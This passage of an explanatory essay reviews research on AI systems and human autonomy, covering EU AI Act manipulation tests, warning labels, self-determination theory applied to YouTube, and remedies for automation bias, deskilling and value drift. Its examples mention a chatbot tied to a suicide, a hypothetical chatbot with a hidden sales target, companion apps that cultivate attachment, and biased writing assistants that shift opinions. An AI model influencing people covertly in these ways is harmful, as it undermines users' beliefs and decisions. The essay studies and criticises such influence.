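Step 1 also has a weakness. It tests only for effects on decisions, but influence can also be aimed at beliefs and values. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. The chatbot's overall personality had no effect on decisions about donating, but it did affect people's emotions and how they saw the chatbot. Pessimistic chatbots left people feeling worse and seemed less trustworthy, yet people tended to donate more after talking to them. A team that tested only the overall effect on decisions might stop at step 1 and miss these effects.

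Krook doubts that such conversations fit the word "subliminal" in the AI Act. A chatbot's messages differ from brief flashes and masked images because people know that they are reading them. Krook thinks conceptual priming, where exposure to an idea makes related thoughts and actions more likely, is a more plausible fit. One of Krook's cases is a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that had promised they would live together in heaven. But Krook thinks priming would be very hard to prove in court, partly because researchers doubt whether subliminal techniques work at all.

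Krook also accepts that the Broad Definition "may encompass some chatbot conversations". The European Commission's guidelines now use nearly the same definition, which makes this objection less serious than it would be under a narrow reading. A chatbot with a secret sales target that its users didn't suspect would fit the Broad Definition well.

Companion chatbots are a harder case. Replika's app store description promises "an actual emotional connection", so a lonely person who becomes attached to it is almost certainly aware of the attempt to create that attachment, and may understand roughly how it works. If Replika fails the test, it will probably fail the effect check, because the user doesn't notice that they have started to take its advice over everyone else's. A team would have to follow users for a long time to find that out.

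### What warnings and labels change

The awareness checks protect people only if awareness helps them resist. If it doesn't, a company could pass all three and influence its users as much as before.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with slanted writing assistants, involving 2,582 people. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. The same suggestions had less influence when people read them as static text, so part of the effect seems to come from working the suggestions into one's own writing. People warned only about bias aren't told this, so they may know about the attempt to influence them but not the method.

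Warnings did reduce persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans each discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants were first warned that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources hostile to their party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from the other side. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion, and they wrote more and argued back more than participants who had no warning.

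It is unclear whether this effect is good for autonomy, because a warning can reduce influence without helping people judge it better. ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and its messages supported the consensus among economists, so the warning made people more resistant to a correction that was probably right.

In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to classify tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. The task had a right answer, and the mistakes were easy to check because participants only had to see which of two cell colours was more common. Emphasising how often the AI was wrong made people less likely to follow its mistakes and to repeat them later without its help. A general warning about error and bias also made them adopt less of the AI's bias.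 In the third experiment, however, people with the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked alone. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier work in which alerts countered biased search rankings by getting people to search more thoroughly.

These warnings may have helped because people could act on them by looking at the cells again or reading more results. Someone writing an opinion with a slanted assistant has no such check, and neither does Alice when she scrolls through her feed. That would explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested the explanation across all these settings.

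People may also know about a distortion and keep using the tool. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. The AI made the writers seem more opinionated and more competent to readers, among other distortions. Writers objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. They may have weighed the drawbacks and accepted them, which would be an autonomous choice, or given in to convenience against their own values, which would be a failure of guidance. The awareness checks can't distinguish between these explanations, because the writers knew about the distortions in either case.

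Labels that only identify a system as AI look even weaker. Krook argues that they can increase trust, citing a Meta-funded study in which people trusted an application more when it was labeled as using AI. Other studies Krook cites found the opposite, so the effect probably depends on the setting. Such a label doesn't tell users what the system is trying to get them to do, so it wouldn't by itself satisfy even the attempt check. The evidence Michaelsen reviewed also suggests that nudges often still influence people when they are disclosed.

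Bermúdez and colleagues can accept all these results, since they never claimed that being aware of an influence was enough to resist it. But a design team can't assume a notice has protected anyone. It should compare people who saw the notice with people who used the same feature without it, and with people who never used the feature. If the notice leaves most of the influence in place, the team should go on to step 3, even if everyone read the notice.

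## How to design AI systems that support autonomy

The awareness checks can help a team identify what is wrong with a feature, but they help less with building a better one. Rafael Calvo and Sebastian Deterding, who helped write the 2023 paper, came to the subject from design research. Much of their work draws on a psychological theory of what people need.

### Self-determination theory and the feeling of autonomy

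The psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic needs: autonomy (feeling willing to do what they are doing), competence (feeling able to do it well) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A patient who gladly lets a doctor she trusts choose her treatment is acting autonomously. Someone who keeps checking social media for fear of missing out may not be, even though nobody is making him do it.

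Calvo, Peters, Ryan and colleagues applied the theory to AI in *Supporting human autonomy in AI systems* (2020). They used the METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), which separates six "spheres" in which a technology can support or frustrate people's needs. Their main example is YouTube and its video recommendation system.

- Adoption concerns why people start using a product. Most viewers choose YouTube freely, but some video makers may feel they have to publish there because it dominates the market.
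- The interface is the buttons and controls. A "skip ad" button gives viewers some control. Autoplay takes some away, because it starts the next video without asking unless the viewer has turned it off.
- Tasks are the particular things people do with the product, such as searching or subscribing. Search opens up a nearly endless choice of videos, while recommendations narrow it and misleading titles draw people into videos they didn't mean to watch.
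- Behaviour is the larger activity that the tasks serve. A student opens a lecture for a course, a recommended video catches his attention, and he forgets that he was studying.
- Life covers effects beyond the product. One person takes up yoga because of YouTube, and another can't stop watching and has less time for friends and work.
- Society includes people who never use the product. Videos help people to organise, but they also spread disinformation that can affect politics for everyone.

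The model is useful because a design can do well in one sphere and badly in another. Calvo and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents wore Fitbit activity trackers for eight weeks. Their need satisfaction and autonomous motivation fell significantly, and in focus groups they described short bursts of motivation from competition, guilt and internal pressure. A team that tested only whether the tracker was easy to use would have missed this.

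However, Calvo and colleagues argued from examples in their YouTube analysis and did not measure any viewers' autonomy. They acknowledge that evidence on whether such models lead to better designs is still emerging. Calvo and Peters declared that they had been paid to train Google, which owns YouTube, in design for wellbeing, and Ryan co-founded a motivation consultancy.

Deterding's research applies self-determination theory to motivational design and to gamification, the use of game elements in other products. In 2022 he and Calvo helped organise a workshop on the theory's place in human-computer interaction (HCI). The workshop proposal, Ballou, Deterding and colleagues' *Self-Determination Theory in HCI* (2022), describes many uses of the theory in the field as "superficial and partial" and notes that researchers on games and on health rarely exchange ideas. Six of the eight organisers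 went on to write a 2026 article, "Self-determination theory in HCI: Advancing the field". The workshop's web page, Positive Computing's *Self-Determination Theory in HCI*, lists the article as the workshop's outcome.

Other reviews support the complaint. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (2024) reviewed research on behaviour-change technologies and found that only four papers used complete, validated questionnaires from the theory. Two more used shortened versions, and most used none. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Roudaut and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 30 years of work and found that researchers used "autonomy" for things as different as a sense of control, material independence and identity. So if suppliers claim that a product "supports autonomy", buyers should ask which kind of autonomy they mean and how they measured it.

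### Feeling autonomous and governing oneself

Bermúdez and colleagues base their 2023 argument on the philosophical idea of autonomy, with its conditions of authenticity and guidance, rather than on self-determination theory. Their opening sentence cites two of Calvo's earlier papers among works that show concern about autonomy in AI ethics. In the 2025 paper, Buijsman and colleagues explicitly distinguish their subject, self-governance, from the "psychological need for feeling autonomous", which they cite Calvo's work with Peters, Vold and Ryan as studying.

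On YouTube, a person can feel autonomous while his authenticity is at risk. Suppose a viewer "likes" a video with mildly bigoted content. The system recommends more of the same, some of it more extreme, and soon most of what he sees takes one side. Each video has thousands of likes, largely because the system showed it to people who were likely to approve. He comes to think that nearly everyone agrees with a view that is in fact marginal. Calvo and colleagues expect him to feel highly autonomous, since he picks every video himself and notices no pressure. But his authenticity is at risk because he is unknowingly basing his beliefs on a distorted sample of opinion.

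The reverse can also happen. A woman who has set an app to block gambling sites may feel thwarted when she tries to open one at midnight, even though the block enforces her own earlier decision.

Calvo and colleagues' working definition of autonomy requires that people feel autonomous and that they are not deceived. Users can't report a deception they haven't noticed, so a designer has to check both. Questionnaires can show whether people feel pressured, and the awareness checks can show whether a feature influences them without their noticing.

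Enjoyment is a poor substitute for either measure. In *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation*, Bennett and Mekler (2024) analysed 497 experiences with technology and found five patterns of motivation, ranging from purposeful use to compulsive use that users considered unhealthy. They also describe bad experiences with activities that people did for their own sake but did not otherwise value.

### A procedure for decision support

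The 2025 paper is about AI that people consult when making their own decisions, such as a system that suggests a diagnosis or drafts a report. Buijsman and colleagues write about competency instead of guidance. Competency covers the mental abilities people need to act on their values. They focus on autonomy within one area of activity, because a doctor could lose the ability to judge scans for herself but remain just as autonomous in the rest of her life.

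A team following their advice would first decide which abilities and values its users need to keep. Some losses are harmless. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot. A programmer might also give up some ability to code alone to produce better code with an AI assistant. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. The table matches the three risks they identify to their remedies, and the middle column adds a sign of each risk that a team could test for.

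| Risk | Sign to test for | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The AI fails without warning | Users accept its wrong answers or reject its right ones | Warning signals, separate roles |
| Users lose skill | They do worse without the AI than they did before they had it | Separate roles, practice without AI |
| Users' values shift unnoticed | Their judgements move towards the system's and stay there | Deliberate friction, adaptation to the user's values |

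### When the AI fails without warning

An AI system's wrong answer usually looks just like a right one, and the system may attach high confidence to both, so users can't tell when to rely on the output and when to stop and examine it. Buijsman and colleagues describe this as damage to metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking, because users go on feeling that the work is going well when it isn't. Problems with some other tools are easier to spot. Someone picking up a shovel can see that the handle is cracked. Radiologists know that an MRI image will be inaccurate if the patient breathes during the scan, and can see it happening and pause.

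Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested what people do in this position, using the same kind of tissue-sorting task as their study of warnings. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 images. About half saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right about 50 images and wrong about all ten images of one type. Students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In a later experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many relied on it anyway. Knowing that a system is sometimes wrong evidently does too little to help people judge a particular case.

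People can also fail to use good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, only slightly more than the 74% scored by doctors without it, although GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The trial used written case descriptions, so the results may not reflect a busy ward.

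Buijsman and colleagues doubt that explaining how the AI reached its answer will help, because tests of popular explanation techniques found that users made no better decisions with them. They recommend specific warning signals instead. A system could flag any case that differs greatly from its training data, since AI is generally less reliable on such cases. It could also point out evidence that the AI has ignored. For example, NarxCare, a system used in prescribing, estimates whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted, based on their past medication purchases. These can include painkillers bought for a pet, so a supporting system could mark prescriptions that came from a vet.

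Buijsman and colleagues expect these signals to help but say empirical evidence is still lacking. The signals can also miss errors. In Vicente and Matute's experiment, the AI was wrong about one image in six, and nothing about those images was unusual, so a flag for unusual cases would probably have stayed off. The vet warning works only if somebody has thought of pets. And if a system warns too often, people will learn to ignore the warnings. A team could test its warnings on cases where it already knows the right answer, counting both the errors users catch and the correct advice they reject.

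Warnings don't help people who would risk too much by acting on them. Doctors who prescribe more than NarxCare advises, for example, may be labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licence. In such a workplace, the employer or regulator also has to change the rules.

### Loss of skill

People who let an AI do the work get less practice. They may also lose confidence in their own judgement, which makes them less willing to overrule the AI when they should. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which students reviewed one another's work with help from an AI tool. When the researchers took the tool away, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. The study did not follow them over a long period, so it is better evidence of dependence on the tool than of lost skill.

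Newer evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Sánchez reports a study that compared examinations doctors did without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a signal that needs further testing, because a before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

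*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. The before and after rates did not differ significantly after adjusting for differences between patients and doctors. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

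The trial is reassuring, but it can't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the adjusted result for the less experienced group is compatible with a drop of about a fifth in the odds of finding a polyp. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors. Because the results are mixed, a hospital should measure its own doctors' unassisted performance before it introduces AI and at intervals afterwards.

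To protect autonomy, Buijsman and colleagues prefer to give the human and the AI separate roles. They argue that skill suffers most when a person's main job is to correct the AI, because errors are rare and attention drifts. They cite a 2023 study by Candelon and colleagues in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft than when the consultants wrote it themselves. People who trust a self-driving car more also take longer to react. Buijsman and colleagues report no such slowing when the person drives and the car gives cues through the pedal and steering wheel.

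A Swedish study of breast screening separated the roles of radiologist and AI. One radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, in place of the usual two radiologists, and the clinic followed up any case that either flagged. This saved a great deal of work and caught more cancers. Separate roles have the best evidence of all the remedies, but that evidence is mostly about the quality of the results. It is only an inference that the radiologists kept their skills, based on the fact that they still read scans unaided. Other arrangements can work too. In a randomised trial of 105,934 participants that Sánchez reviews, radiologists reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their workload fell by 44%.

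Some work can't be divided this way. A coding assistant, for example, has to work on the same code as the programmer. For such work, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, much as pilots and doctors already have to keep their skills up to date. They think this practice matters most for high-risk tasks and for people who are still learning, but they say they know of no empirical results on whether it helps.

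In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, 99 people classified 40 images alone before they got help from a biased AI. On the type of image that the AI got wrong, their error rate rose from 7% without it to 37% with it. This suggests that being able to do a task unaided won't by itself stop people from following bad advice. But they had only a few minutes' practice at an easy task, so we can't infer much from it about whether monthly sessions would keep a surgeon's skills intact.

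### Unnoticed shifts in values

An AI system can also change the standards its users judge by. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, 199 people classified 60 images, and half of the people had help from the biased AI. Everyone then classified 25 more images without it. On the type of image that the AI had got wrong, people who had used it still made errors 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the others. The researchers also included five new images with equal numbers of light and dark cells, which had no right answer. Former AI users classified an average of 2.9 of these in line with the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for the others.

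Buijsman and colleagues cite this result alongside the opinionated writing assistant. It adds evidence that people can keep an AI's bias after they stop using it, though it shows this only for a short time and for judgments of cell colours, not values. They hypothesise that value shifts build up over repeated use. They think people from outside the West may be most at risk, because the leading language models tend to reflect Western, and particularly American, values.

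One remedy is deliberate friction, which slows users down so that they think about what they are doing. For example, a writing assistant might ask for the user's own view in a sentence before it offers any text. Buijsman and colleagues call friction promising but say it needs more empirical work. Sánchez similarly proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting an AI, but says the benefit is untested. In Vicente and Matute's study, participants instead practised alone on one set of images, then saw the AI's advice alongside each new one. It might work better to have people commit to an answer on every case before they see the advice.

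Friction takes away some of the convenience that people use AI for. If an assistant asks users for their view before every email, they will type anything to get past the question, or move to a competitor that doesn't ask. Friction can also frustrate users' felt need for autonomy. Calvo and colleagues cite being forced to click through unwanted pages as an example of a minor infringement. As a partial solution, they suggest explaining the reason for an imposition so that users can endorse it. A team could keep the pauses for decisions where values matter, such as a job rejection or a political post, and let users choose how often they appear.

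Buijsman and colleagues would combine friction with systems that adapt to each user's values, because checking every suggestion for a hidden slant becomes exhausting when a system is far from what the user believes. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards broadly shared values such as care and respect, but Buijsman and colleagues want more variation, to reflect people's cultures and experience. They say much work remains, especially on the values of groups that current systems represent badly.

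This is the riskiest of their proposals. A system has to collect intimate personal data to learn someone's values and adapt to them, and Buijsman and colleagues warn in a footnote about the loss of privacy and the risk of bias. They don't discuss the fact that a record of what a person cares about is also what an advertiser or a campaign would need to persuade them, as with the make-up adverts matched to personality. A system that infers values from behaviour may also adapt to preferences it produced itself. YouTube's recommendations already adapt to the viewer, which is how they mislead him in the bigoted-video example.

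A safer version would have users state their values, let them see and correct the record, and keep that record from anyone who sells or targets adverts. It should also continue to show people good arguments against their views, because a system that only confirms those views gives people little reason to examine their beliefs.
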